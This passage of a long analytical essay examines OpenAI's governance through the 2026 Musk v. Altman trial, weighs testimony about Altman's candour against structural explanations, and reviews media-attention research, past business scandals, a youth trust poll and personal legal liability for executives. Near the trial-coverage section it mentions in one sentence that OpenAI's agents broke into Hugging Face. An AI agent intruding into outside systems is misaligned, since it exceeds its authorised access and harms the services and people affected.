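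The trial began in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). Much of the testimony was about Altman's honesty, although the legal claims were about a charity's money. The Mendocino Voice reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, while cross-examining Altman, listed four former colleagues (Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley) who had testified that Altman had lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but disagreed with it. Asked about his dismissal, he spoke of "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

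Sutskever and Murati now run AI companies, which gives them a reason to think badly of a competitor. But Sutskever owned a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, so he could have lost a lot of money if his testimony hurt the company. He also wrote his document while he still worked there. This makes it more likely that he believed what he wrote, though he could still have been wrong about Altman's intentions.

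On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue once he knew enough to bring the case, and the jurors concluded that he had waited longer. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted it and dismissed Musk's claims, including the one against Microsoft.

The court never decided whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose, because the jurors did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The Decoder (2026) reported that they answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, they did not reach the claim that Microsoft had helped, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying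 to hire away its staff. The judge said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding, which concerned only when Musk knew.

The verdict therefore neither confirmed nor rejected the testimony that Altman was dishonest. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

### What each explanation predicts

If oversight failed because Altman lacked candour, the board could have done its job under a more honest chief executive in the same company. But a more honest chief executive would have made little difference if the company's structure was the cause, because investors and employees could overrule the directors anyway.

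| Question | Expected if candour was decisive | Expected if structure was decisive | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did directors have the information they needed? | No, because Altman withheld it | Perhaps, but it would not have helped them | Former directors testified that he misled them; he denies trying to |
| Did the dismissal hold once directors acted? | Yes | No | Altman was back in four days |
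| What did insiders who distrusted Altman do? | Backed his removal to the end | Backed his return to save the company | Sutskever and Murati wanted him back |
| Did complaints about him begin before OpenAI became a huge business? | Yes | Mostly not | Amodei's complaints date from before he left in 2020 |
| Did his rivals build AI companies without outside profit? | Some did | None did | Musk and Amodei both founded for-profit companies |

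The behaviour of Sutskever and Murati is the best evidence for the structural explanation. Both already believed that Altman had deceived people, but they supported his return because they thought the company would not survive without him. A fully informed board would have faced the same threat to the company's survival.

Employees' shares may have made the threat stronger. Most employees would have lost money if OpenAI had collapsed, and Sutskever's stake, one of the largest, was later worth $7 billion. But nobody has shown how many of the 700 acted to protect their shares and how many acted because they liked Altman or thought the directors had behaved badly.

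Staff pressure didn't always favour Altman. When OpenAI's executives discussed the plan to make governments compete, several employees talked about quitting, and the executives dropped it. Page Hedley, who worked on policy at the company, told The New Yorker that the risk of losing staff mattered more to Altman than the risk of war between great powers. If Hedley is right, OpenAI's employees could overrule its chief executive as well as its board, and in 2023 they happened to side with the chief executive.

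The personal explanation better accounts for the events that led to the dismissal. OpenAI's need for capital can explain why it wanted a deal with Microsoft, but not why a chief executive would deny that a clause was in the contract or leave the Indian release out of a long briefing. If the accounts of these incidents are accurate, a candid leader could have raised just as much money and kept the directors better informed.

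Altman's personal qualities also played a part in his return. One technology executive who had worked with him told The New Yorker that he was "unbelievably persuasive". Another chief executive, with the same investors and the same shares to offer, might not have won over so many people in a weekend. The directors also made his return easier by telling employees only that he had not been "consistently candid", which gave them little reason to risk their jobs on the board's judgement. If the board had published two or three documented examples, it might have kept Murati and some of the staff on its side, although Microsoft's offer would still have been open.

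Most plausibly, doubts about Altman's candour caused his dismissal, and money, staff and the directors' poor preparation caused its reversal. If so, Altman's conduct and the company's structure are both partly right as explanations, because they concern different failures. The directors first lacked reliable information and then, when they acted on what they had, lacked the practical power to enforce their decision.

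Each explanation also serves someone's interests. Musk wanted Altman removed, so he had good reason to emphasise Altman's dishonesty. Altman had good reason to emphasise OpenAI's need for capital, because if the company could not have survived as a pure nonprofit, it would be unfair to blame him for changing it.

### Gadinis's proposal

On the day of the verdict, the law professor Stavros Gadinis argued in Fortune that the trial had focused on the wrong question. In his view, Musk and Altman were both promising the public that their personal stewardship would keep AI safe, which would make safety depend on "having the right billionaire in the room." Musk presented himself as the defender of the original charity, and Altman presented himself as the man who had made its mission affordable.

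This is slightly unfair to Altman, who testified that the founders hadn't wanted artificial general intelligence under any one person's control, "no matter how good their intents are". He also recalled his co-founders asking Musk what would happen to OpenAI if he died while in control of it. By Altman's account, Musk replied that control might pass to his children. The founders were asking a good question about the company's structure. But Altman's own answer to the problem of control, in the pact with Brockman and Sutskever, was a personal promise to step down, made without the board's knowledge.

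For Gadinis, the events of November 2023 are the clearest evidence that a company's legal form can't protect its mission. The charter gave the board power over the chief executive, and investors and staff took it back. "The capital won," he writes. He doesn't expect Congress to write good rules in time, so he wants the law to control how companies make their own. His proposal has three parts:

- **Policy choice.** A company should set its safety policies through a documented process, with expert advice, named decision-makers and written reasons.
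- **Organised action.** Particular senior officers should be responsible for carrying out those policies, and should answer for what happens when a model reaches a capability threshold.
- **Monitoring.** The company should audit its own compliance and report the results to a board committee that is independent and expert enough to act on them.

Courts would enforce this through what Gadinis calls a "social business judgment standard". Under the existing business judgment rule, American courts generally leave directors' decisions alone if the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest. Gadinis would extend the same kind of scrutiny to decisions about AI safety. A judge could ask whether the people who released a model had gone through a serious process, but would not rule on whether the model was too dangerous to release.

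For the release that led to the imagined hospital attack, these rules would have required a written policy on when to release a model, a named officer responsible for applying it, and a record of the safety staff's objections and the reasons for overruling them. The chief executive could still have made the same decision, but he would have had to give a reason that a court might later read.

The proposal would have helped OpenAI's directors get information. An audit that reported directly to them should have found the missed review in India, so McCauley would not have had to hear about it in a corridor. The audit would also have given the directors documents to show the staff when they dismissed Altman.

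But it is much weaker against the problem Gadinis himself emphasises. The old board already had three outside directors without shares, and together with Sutskever they did act. Microsoft and the employees could have threatened to leave just as easily if the board had had perfect audits. To prevent such threats, a remedy would have to change who can take the staff and computing power elsewhere, or bind the investors and the rival employer as well as the board. Gadinis also doesn't say who could bring a case under his standard, which matters because Musk's claims failed without any ruling on the conduct he complained about.

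### The case for examining Altman's candour anyway

Critics of Altman can accept most of this and still deny that the trial and the New Yorker investigation were about the wrong thing. In 2023, OpenAI's governance looked strong on paper, with a charitable mission, a nonprofit in control and three outside directors who held no shares. People learned how weak these arrangements were largely by asking whether Altman had told the truth.

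For instance, examining whether Altman had misled the directors revealed that the board could not reliably learn of a missed safety review except through him or a chance conversation. Examining whether he had kept his promises revealed that OpenAI had publicly committed computing power without a mechanism to ensure it was provided. The three founders' private pact to resign gave OpenAI a second, informal way to remove its chief executive, which alarmed the official board when it later found out.

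Some of Altman's harshest critics draw conclusions about structure from his conduct. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Marcus starts from the evidence about Altman's honesty. He thinks Altman alone should not decide whether to release a model that could enable a massive cyberattack or bioweapon, and he wants outside review of such decisions. His conclusion is close to Gadinis's, but he reaches it by distrusting a particular person.

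Gadinis could answer that the remedy shouldn't depend on the scandal. If OpenAI needs outside review only because Altman is untrustworthy, it can drop the review when he leaves. If the court had removed Altman, as Musk asked, his successor would still have had to satisfy the same investors.

Any system of documents and audits relies on people to supply accurate information, and someone who withholds facts from directors can also withhold them from an auditor. A chief executive's record of candour is therefore useful to regulators and boards, and they can use it without a theory of his personality or a view on his private life.

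### What a single case can establish

OpenAI's history is a counterexample to the rule that directors can control a chief executive as long as they have the legal power to dismiss him and enough independence to use it. It also shows that insiders can think a leader is dishonest and still want him back, so the fact that he keeps his job is poor evidence that the people around him trust him.

The case doesn't show how often boards of this kind fail, or how a candid leader would have fared with the same board. It also can't settle whether structure or Altman's candour was decisive, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose an observer starts by thinking the two explanations equally likely. She judges that Altman's rapid return had an 80% chance of happening if structure was decisive and a 40% chance if candour was, so the return moves the odds from 1:1 to 2:1 in favour of structure.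 She also judges that sworn testimony from several colleagues about deception had a 60% chance if structure was decisive and a 90% chance if candour was. This multiplies the odds by 60/90, which brings them down to 4:3, or about a 57% chance that structure was decisive. The two facts barely separate the explanations because both facts were fairly likely under either one.

Comparisons with other companies would help more. If the board of another frontier AI company dismissed a leader his colleagues considered honest, and investors and staff forced it to take him back, that would be strong evidence for the structural explanation. If a board with investors as dependent and staff as mobile as OpenAI's dismissed its leader and did not have to reinstate him, the peculiarities of Altman and his directors would look more important.

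If OpenAI's safety committee used its power to halt the release of a model that Altman, the investors and most of the staff wanted to ship, the dispute could be compared with the one in 2023. The committee would probably be better prepared than the directors were then, but employees could still threaten to leave, and rivals would be glad to hire them.

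## Whether attention to executives crowds out attention to institutions

Doubts about Altman's honesty led Marcus to ask who else should have a say over risky releases. Critics of the focus on personality think doubts about a leader seldom lead to such questions. They think stories about Altman and Musk mostly draw attention away from boards, owners and laws.

### What displacement requires

Displacement makes AI governance worse only if three things are true:

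1. Journalists, the public and lawmakers have limited attention for AI companies.
2. Coverage of leaders replaces coverage of structure that would otherwise have appeared.
3. Lawmakers do less about structure as a result.

Personal stories might instead lead people to learn about institutions, as when a reader who came for a feud between billionaires learns how a nonprofit can control a company. Or coverage of leaders and coverage of structure might be independent, perhaps because different reporters write them for different readers.

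Suppose a newspaper publishes ten stories a week about AI companies, and then a scandal breaks about one of their chief executives. These invented figures illustrate what might happen next.

| | Stories about leaders | Stories about structure | Structure's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scandal | 4 | 6 | 60% |
| After it, with displacement | 9 | 3 | 25% |
| After it, if the two are independent | 9 | 6 | 40% |
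| After it, if the scandal draws people in | 9 | 8 | 47% |

The share of coverage about structure falls in all three cases, even when the paper publishes more about structure than before. So a critic who points out that most coverage of AI companies is about personalities also has to show that more stories about structure would have appeared if the scandal hadn't happened.

### Competition for attention

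*The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), by the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk, is the classic account of limited attention. It describes social problems as competing for attention in public arenas such as newspapers, legislatures and courts. Each arena has a finite "carrying capacity", since a front page has room for only a few stories and a committee has time for only a few hearings. A problem also needs continuing drama to keep its place, which gives a quarrel between founders an advantage over the rules for electing directors.

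But a problem can survive without being famous. Hudson's *Celebrity status* quotes a summary in which a few problems achieve celebrity, a larger number keep some public attention because professionals and activists work on them, and most remain at the margins. The rules for electing directors could stay in the middle group for years if enough lawyers and campaigners cared about them. Hilgartner and Bosk also thought that attention in one arena feeds attention in others, as when a newspaper investigation leads to a hearing. Their model therefore allows attention to one subject either to displace attention to another or to increase it, and doesn't measure how common either is.

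In *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, Zhu (1992) measured how the federal budget deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession, the three issues that worried Americans most in 1990 and 1991, competed for public attention. Zhu counted stories about each issue on the front page of the New York Times and on three television networks' evening news over 48 weeks. Sixteen national polls gave the share of people who named each issue as the country's most important problem, and Zhu estimated the shares for the weeks between polls by linear interpolation.

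In Zhu's model, coverage of an issue recruits people who were worried about something else. With only two issues, the weekly change in the share of people worried about the deficit is

b × (deficit stories × share worried about the war) − c × (war stories × share worried about the deficit),

where all four quantities come from the week before, and b and c measure how strongly coverage recruits. Suppose b and c are both 0.01. If there were 10 deficit stories and 20 war stories last week, and 30% of people were worried about the war and 20% about the deficit, then deficit coverage gains 3 percentage points and war coverage takes away 4. Concern about the deficit falls by 1 point.

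The deficit and the war competed for public attention, about equally strongly in each direction. War stories drew attention away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and deficit stories drew it back around the federal government shutdown that October. Stories about the war and the deficit made people more worried about the recession, however. Zhu thought this was probably because reporters kept speculating about how either would affect the economy.

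The polls may have created some of the competition, since someone who names the war as the single most important problem can't also name the deficit. Zhu answers that people name only four or five problems on average even when they can list as many as they like. Zhu also mentions research on AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases that found coverage of one either had no effect on the others or helped them.

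It is hard to explain a chief executive or his board for long without mentioning the other. An article about Altman's dismissal has to say who dismissed him and how they were able to, but an article about his feud with Musk can leave the board out completely.

### The owner of the Sewol ferry

Competition between a war and a deficit is only indirect evidence about leaders and institutions. *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda* (Jang and Park, 2017) examines a much closer case, the competition between two targets of blame for the same disaster.

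The Sewol, a South Korean ferry, capsized in April 2014, and more than 300 people died, most of them high school students. Much of the early anger was at the government for a badly run rescue. Attention then spread to the ferry's owner, Byung-eun Yu. Newspapers uncovered his religious sect, and the police searched the country for him until he was found dead. Many South Koreans suspected that the government was using him as a scapegoat.

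Jang and Park followed the coverage for 122 days on blogs, Twitter and more than 200 news websites. After allowing for the day of the week and for gradual trends, they found that attention to the government was lower on days when attention to Yu was higher. In online news as a whole, when attention to Yu was one standard deviation higher (roughly a typical day-to-day swing), attention to the government was 0.29 standard deviations lower.

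The trade-off was slightly stronger in liberal papers (−0.42 and −0.38) than in the two conservative papers (−0.28 and −0.37), the opposite of what we would expect if conservative papers had been protecting a conservative president. It also appeared on Twitter (−0.36), where space is practically unlimited, so Jang and Park suggest that the limit may be people's own attention. But Twitter users may have been following the newspapers, because news coverage of Yu predicted later tweets about him.

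This is the best evidence for the second step of the displacement claim, but the paper's chart plots the two targets as proportions of all Sewol coverage. If the statistical analysis also used proportions, the wave of stories about Yu's death would have lowered the government's share even if newspapers published as much about the government as before, as in the example of the invented newspaper. The search for stories about the government also included the president's name, so it counted attention to a leader as attention to an institution.

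The third step fits this case poorly. In November 2014 South Korea's parliament passed a law creating a special commission to investigate the disaster and another that dissolved the coast guard and reorganised the emergency services. It also passed a law, commonly known by Yu's name, to make it easier to recover the proceeds of crime. Yu's notoriety did not stop lawmakers from changing institutions, though they might have acted sooner or gone further if the press had ignored him.

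### How stories about single cases affect blame

Stories about individuals might change whom people hold responsible, even if the amount of structural coverage stays the same. Critics of personality-driven news often support this point with the political scientist Shanto Iyengar's *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), which distinguishes episodic news, which reports a particular event or person, from thematic news, which reports trends and background. FrameWorks Institute's *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017) illustrates the difference with two newspaper stories about American health care. One describes Reuben Robinson, a 22-year-old shop supervisor whose job didn't provide health insurance. The other describes a plan to repair New Hampshire's health system.

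Iyengar showed people television news that covered an issue either thematically or episodically, and then asked them who was responsible for it. Springer and Harwood (2023) summarise the results for poverty, crime and unemployment. People who saw thematic reports tended to blame failed government programmes, the political climate or the economy, while those who saw reports about particular poor people were more likely to blame the poor. A summary of Iyengar's book *Is Anyone Responsible?* adds that episodic coverage of poverty reduced support for government programmes.

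Iyengar's research on episodic news doesn't show that a story about Altman will make people blame him and forget about regulation, because the individuals in the news reports he studied were poor people and criminals, who don't run institutions. *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues* (Iyengar, 1996) criticizes episodic news for hiding the connection between social problems and what political leaders do or fail to do. Iyengar worried that powerful people escape attention, which is nearly the opposite of the complaint that AI executives get too much of it.

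Episodic coverage is also not the same thing as coverage of leaders. A story about the imagined hospital attack could be any of these:

| | About the leader | About the structure |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic | The chief executive overruled his safety staff | The board had no power to stop this release |
| Thematic | Chief executives have often overruled safety staff | Few AI companies let anyone else stop a release |

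Later research has made the effect of episodic news look less predictable. Boukes (2022), in *Episodic and Thematic Framing Effects on the Attribution of Responsibility*, linked an analysis of Dutch news about the economic crisis of 2009–2015 to a survey that followed 3,270 people. Episodic news made people less likely to blame individual citizens, which contradicts Iyengar's pattern. It also made people less likely to blame politicians, which fits the pattern, but mainly among those with right-wing economic views.

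In *Catch me if you can*, Geise and Maubach found that a report about a particular case can make readers hold politicians more responsible, as well as individuals. They tracked the eyes of 143 people who read either an episodic report about animal welfare, which focused on a particular case, or a thematic one, which covered the wider issue. Both had matching photographs. People looked at the episodic report for longer, assigned more responsibility to both groups, and became more supportive of stricter animal welfare laws. The statistical analysis suggested that longer viewing led to more political blame, which then led to more support for the laws. This is one small experiment, and it may not apply to coverage of technology billionaires, who don't arouse the sympathy that neglected animals do.

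Whom the public blames may also affect what lawmakers do. *Framing Layoffs* (Brutger and Guisinger, 2021) argues that when a factory closes, the explanation in the news affects whom the public blames, which policies people want and therefore what politicians have reason to do. If the public blames a dangerous AI release on one reckless chief executive, a senator can satisfy voters by publicly criticizing him, but the senator has more reason to change the law if people think the law allowed the release. A story that includes both explanations might lead to both public criticism and a change in the law.

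### Enron, Facebook and FTX

In three American business scandals, the public and the press paid enormous attention to particular executives, but the legal results were very different.

Public attention to Enron's leaders didn't prevent structural reform. The energy company went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding its debts, and Kenneth Lay, Jeffrey Skilling and Andrew Fastow, who had led it, became household names. In July 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a new regulator for auditors, stopped accounting firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and required the audit committees of listed companies' boards to be independent. It also made chief executives personally certify their companies' accounts.

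Attention to Enron's executives may not have caused much of the 2002 accounting reform. The executives were already notorious in April, when the House of Representatives passed a weaker bill. In late June another company, WorldCom, admitted to a multibillion-dollar accounting fraud, and within three weeks the Senate had passed a stronger bill by 97 votes to 0. The second scandal made it hard to believe that the problem was limited to a few crooks at Enron. Share prices were also falling, an election was approaching, and senators already had a bill ready after months of hearings.

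The details of Enron's fraud probably helped as well. Fastow had run partnerships that kept debt off the company's books, so explaining what he had done meant explaining how auditors and directors had let him do it.

Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress for about ten hours over two days in April 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. The hearings received a lot of television coverage, but Congress has still not passed a general federal privacy law. This looks like a good example of attention to an executive displacing attention to institutions.

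The details don't fit that explanation very well. Members of Congress kept working on privacy bills for years, and in 2022 a House committee approved one by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it. Lawmakers were paying attention to structure but disagreed about it, mainly over whether a federal law should override stronger state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue. Technology companies lobbied hard on both points.

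Institutions outside Congress did act. California passed a privacy law in June 2018, helped by a ballot campaign that had begun before the scandal. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection regulator, fined Facebook $5 billion. It also required the company's board to form an independent privacy committee and Zuckerberg to personally certify compliance at regular intervals.

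The crypto exchange FTX lost its customers' money and collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud a year later. Reporters wrote a lot about his hair, his shorts, his philanthropy and his housemates. Congress passed no law on crypto exchanges in the two years after the collapse. In July 2025 it passed a major crypto law, but that law dealt with stablecoins, which are tokens designed to hold a fixed value, rather than exchanges.

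Attention to an executive most plausibly displaced attention to institutions in the case of Bankman-Fried. Because he had committed an old-fashioned fraud, other crypto companies could present him as one criminal whom existing law had dealt with. The attention to him also hurt a structural reform, a bill to regulate crypto exchanges that he had lobbied for, but it did so because his disgrace discredited the bill, not because it crowded the bill out.

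But there were other obstacles. Two financial regulators and their allies in Congress disagreed about who should supervise crypto, the industry spent heavily on the 2024 elections, and FTX's main exchange operated from the Bahamas, where much American regulation didn't apply. The European Union had agreed on the main terms of its crypto law in June 2022, several months before most Europeans had heard of Bankman-Fried.

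These cases show that heavy attention to leaders can coincide with major reform, partial reform or hardly any. They can't show how much the attention mattered, because we can't observe the same scandals with obscure executives. The 2008 financial crisis, which had no single villain, offers a rough comparison. In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a huge reform of banking. That fits the idea that attention to executives crowds out attention to institutions, but a simpler explanation for the reform is that the crisis did far more damage than Enron or FTX.

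The leader's conduct seems to matter as much as his fame. A scandal leads more easily to structural reform when the misconduct depended on a weakness that other companies share, as Enron's did. On that basis, a story about an AI executive misleading his board about a safety review is more useful than one about him insulting a rival.

### What young Americans think of AI executives

In August 2026, CNBC and Generation Lab, a polling company, asked just over 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whom they trusted "to act responsibly on AI". TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) gives the results for nine executives.

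| Executive | Company | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | 35% |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | 31% |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX (xAI) | 30% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 29% |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | 26–29% |
| Sundar Pichai | Google | 26% |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 24% |
| Peter Thiel | Palantir | 21% |
| Alex Karp | Palantir | 19% |

Amodei's low score is surprising given his reputation for caution, but he may be less well known. *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 69% said they "don't trust" Altman and 81% said the same of Karp. Those figures and the trust figures add up to exactly 100%, so respondents apparently couldn't say they had never heard of someone. A person who doesn't know who Amodei is would probably choose "don't trust".

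TechSpot reports that 40% of the same respondents thought the federal government must set rules for AI, 36% preferred an independent expert body, and only 8% thought AI should go unregulated. If each person could choose only one answer, 76% wanted somebody outside the companies to set the rules. Since 69% distrusted Altman, at least 45% (69 + 76 − 100) must then have both distrusted him and wanted outside rules.

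So distrusting a leader doesn't stop people from wanting structural controls. But the poll isn't evidence that distrust makes people want them, because about 52% (0.69 × 0.76) would hold both opinions even if the two were unrelated. To test this, the pollsters would have to report whether people who distrust the executives support regulation more than people who trust them.

The distrust may have little to do with these nine people. In a separate Generation Lab poll that month, for Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 36% of the same age group trusted neither party to bring down the cost of living, a larger share than trusted either party. Stewart and Tanner (2026), in *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z’s trust in AI*, connect young people's hostility to a decade of declining trust in technology and social media companies. They think guardrails, such as protections for workers and intellectual property,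 would do more to win back trust than better publicity. Older Americans are uneasy too. In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that adults in general had little trust in AI and were more concerned than excited about it.

A chief executive with a better reputation might therefore not make young people much less worried about AI.

### The argument among AI safety writers

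People who write about AI safety also disagree about how much to discuss leaders, especially Altman. Some think their community has become far too interested in him. They say it is naive to treat him as uniquely scheming, and they attribute the interest to tribalism and a taste for gossip. They would rather ask which causes of danger are important, neglected and possible to change.

Altman's honesty is important, but newspapers already cover it. Another essay about him probably adds little to what The New Yorker has reported and several witnesses have said under oath. A careful reading of OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general might add more, because far fewer people will do it. It is also more plausible that attention to executives displaces attention to institutions in a small community than in the national press, since a few dozen people may do most of the serious writing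 on AI company governance, and each has limited time.

Writers on the other side give several reasons to keep examining leaders and companies:

- Some AI safety supporters helped or trusted OpenAI in its early years. They need to understand what went wrong if they want to avoid repeating it.
- Governments may regulate a company more gently if its leaders seem responsible and sincere, so it matters whether they are.
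- Talented researchers keep joining whichever company has the best reputation for safety, and may be mistaken about it.
- Safety measures might exist and be affordable, but some leaders might not bother to use them. A few people in the field may not even mind if AI replaces humanity.

The points about governments and researchers are good reasons to examine companies, but not necessarily their leaders' personalities. A researcher choosing an employer should care at least as much about who can stop a release as about whether the chief executive means well. The last point is the strongest argument for studying leaders' character, and it fits the evidence that leaders have the most freedom over how carefully their own companies behave.

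### A test using the 2026 trial

The trial of Musk's lawsuit in April and May 2026 offers a way to test whether attention to executives displaces attention to institutions in AI news. Some journalists said openly that the story was about the men involved. Semafor told its readers that the case, though billed as being about nonprofit governance, was really about putting two of the world's most controversial men on trial. Axios' *Musk vs. Altman is about what we don't already know* argued that what mattered was whether either side could expose damaging information about the other. It added that technology investors often say they back people rather than projects.

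Two commentaries can't show how coverage as a whole changed. A researcher could collect every article about the five frontier AI companies from, say, twenty news outlets between February and June 2026. Two people would independently label each paragraph as about a leader's character, structure, both or neither. They would label paragraphs rather than whole articles because a story with Musk in its headline might contain the clearest account of OpenAI's ownership that its readers ever see. The researcher would then count the paragraphs in each category instead of calculating shares.

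A rise or fall during the trial could have other causes, so the study needs a comparison. One option is to compare reporters whom editors sent to the trial with other AI reporters at the same outlets. These are invented results:

| Paragraphs about structure each week | February and March | During the trial | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporters at the trial | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| Other AI reporters | 100 | 90 | −10 |

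The other reporters' figure suggests that structural coverage would have fallen by 10 paragraphs a week even without the trial, so the reporters who attended wrote about 30 fewer a week because of it. But if editors had asked the others to fill the gap, their total might have risen to 140, and the outlets would have published as much about structure as before. The researcher would therefore also have to check each outlet's total.

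*How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King 2019) lists the usual obstacles to this kind of research. Researchers can rarely assign news at random, outlets compete for the same readers, and a single story can affect everyone, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Comparing the periods just before and after a surprising event partly solves these problems. The start of the trial was expected, and the New Yorker investigation also came out in April, so the comparison period should end in March. The verdict was closer to a surprise, because it came sooner than most editors could have planned for.

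The weeks after the verdict are therefore especially informative. Coverage of the two men's characters presumably dropped once the testimony ended. If that coverage had been displacing coverage of structure, structural coverage should then have recovered. If it had been drawing attention to structure, structural coverage should have dropped too, and if the two are independent, it should have stayed about the same. The study should end before July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and gave reporters new reasons to write about both.

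Testing whether coverage affects lawmakers would be harder. A researcher could apply the same labels to transcripts of congressional hearings and check whether members asked fewer questions about boards, audits and liability after the trial than before. But Congress holds few hearings on AI companies, and a law can take years to pass, so studying one trial would reveal little about how coverage affects legislation.

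An experiment could show more about how the public reacts. King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White persuaded 48 mostly small news outlets to publish articles on agreed subjects at randomly chosen times, then measured how much people discussed those subjects online. Outlets could run the same kind of experiment with two kinds of article about one AI company, one about its chief executive and one about who controls it. If the article about the chief executive led more people to discuss the board or support new rules, critics of personality focus would have to give up much of their case.

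### Threats and violence

Making one person the face of a technology can also put that person in danger. In April 2026, attackers targeted Altman's home. The New Yorker investigation appeared the same month, but the timing is not evidence that it prompted the attackers. Executives who had received little press coverage have also been attacked, such as Brian Thompson, who ran the insurer UnitedHealthcare and was unknown to most Americans before a gunman killed him in December 2024.

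Violence is wrong regardless of its effect on governance, and it probably makes governance worse. A frightened executive has good reason to avoid public meetings and to see fewer people who disagree with him. Companies can present peaceful critics as dangerous, and some critics will keep quiet to avoid being associated with an attack. Journalists can lower the risk with almost no loss of scrutiny by leaving out home addresses, families and daily routines, because readers don't need these details to judge whether a chief executive told his board the truth.

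## How personal legal accountability can make organisations safer

After Enron, Congress made chief executives certify their companies' accounts, and after Cambridge Analytica, the Federal Trade Commission made Zuckerberg certify Facebook's privacy compliance. Both are examples of role accountability, because the duty applies to whoever holds the job.

Lawmakers could fine the company instead of penalising individuals. That would often be enough, but it can fail badly when breaking the rules is profitable and hard to detect.

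### When a company fine is too small

Suppose the law requires an AI company to finish certain safety tests before releasing a model. Skipping them would let the company release early and earn an extra $500 million. The regulator has a 10% chance of finding out, and the fine is $1 million. The expected cost of breaking the law is

0.10 × $1 million = $0.1 million,

so the company comes out $499.9 million ahead on average. To cancel the gain, the fine would have to be

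$500 million / 0.10 = $5 billion.

A $5 billion fine would match the one Facebook received over privacy in 2019. A young company might not be able to pay it, and a court might think the sum absurd for one set of skipped tests. Shareholders who knew nothing about the decision would bear most of the loss, and the executive who made it might have sold his shares and left.

Economists usually base the fine on the harm rather than the gain. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, say that a company that sometimes escapes liability should pay the harm divided by the chance of being held liable. If the early release did $200 million of harm and the chance was one in ten, the fine would be $2 billion. The company would still release early because it would gain more than it expected to pay. Lawmakers who want the tests done even then need the larger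 fine, based on the gain. For a model that could help criminals shut down hospitals, the harm could easily exceed the gain, and then a fine based on harm would also deter the release.

### Why punish a person as well

Polinsky and Shavell concluded that the state should sometimes punish employees even if their company already pays for all the harm they cause, because the company's own penalties are weak. The company can dismiss an employee, who may find another job, or sue them, but it can't collect more than they own.

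In one numerical example, an employee has a 4% chance of causing an accident that does $500,000 of harm if they are careless, and a 1% chance if they are careful. Being careful costs the employee the equivalent of $2,000 in effort but reduces the expected harm by $15,000, so it is worthwhile for society.

It isn't worthwhile for the employee, though. Taking care lowers the chance of an accident by three percentage points, so a self-interested employee will bother only if an accident would cost them at least

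$2,000 / 0.03 ≈ $66,700.

In the example, the harshest penalty the company can impose is withholding the employee's wages of about $32,000. If the state adds a $100,000 fine, the employee stands to lose about $133,000 and so takes care. The company has to pay slightly higher wages to make up for the risk of being fined, but it still benefits, because it pays for fewer accidents and its total cost per employee falls from $50,000 to $38,000.

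The company in the model wants careful employees because it pays for all the harm. By contrast, the AI company with the $1 million fine expects to pay almost nothing, so it would profit from a chief executive who skips the tests.

Suppose the early release would add $20 million to the value of the chief executive's shares. These invented figures show how different arrangements might affect a leader who cared only about money.

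| What happens if the regulator finds out | Expected personal cost | Personal gain from early release | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the company pays a fine | About $0 | $20 million | Release early |
| He pays a $1 million fine | $0.1 million | $20 million | Release early |
| He pays a $250 million fine | $25 million | $20 million | Finish the tests |
| The company reimburses his $250 million fine | $0 | $20 million | Release early |
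| He pays the $250 million fine, but the company gives him a $10 million bonus for releasing early | $25 million | $30 million | Release early |

Personal liability changes the decision only if the penalty is large enough and the leader personally bears it. Insurance or an indemnity, a company's promise to cover its managers' legal costs and fines, can remove the threat completely. A bonus can also outweigh the penalty, and in this example the bonus would cost the company only 2% of what it earned by releasing early.

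Higher pay can strengthen or weaken deterrence. A chief executive who would lose a large salary if caught breaking the law has more reason to obey it. But if his pay depends on taking the risk that the penalty is meant to deter, it undoes the penalty's effect.

Polinsky and Shavell would allow insurance and indemnities for employees as long as the company and the employee together are liable for the full harm. The insurer or company that takes on the employee's risk then has a reason to weigh the benefit of protecting the employee against the danger of making them careless. This condition isn't met when the company's liability is far too small, as in the early release.

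Prison and industry bans are harder to offset than fines, because an insurer can't serve them on an executive's behalf. But prison is expensive and takes a person out of work, so Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) treat it as a second-best option for when people can't afford an adequate fine or a statute caps fines too low. Polinsky and Shavell (1993) assumed that few chief executives were worth more than several million dollars. Some AI executives could pay hundreds of millions, but hardly any statute allows a fine that large on one person, so caps are still a problem.

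### Punishing carelessness rather than accidents

The state could punish an employee after every accident (strict liability) or only if the employee took less care than the law required (negligence). Polinsky and Shavell recommend strict liability for the company and a negligence rule for the employee.

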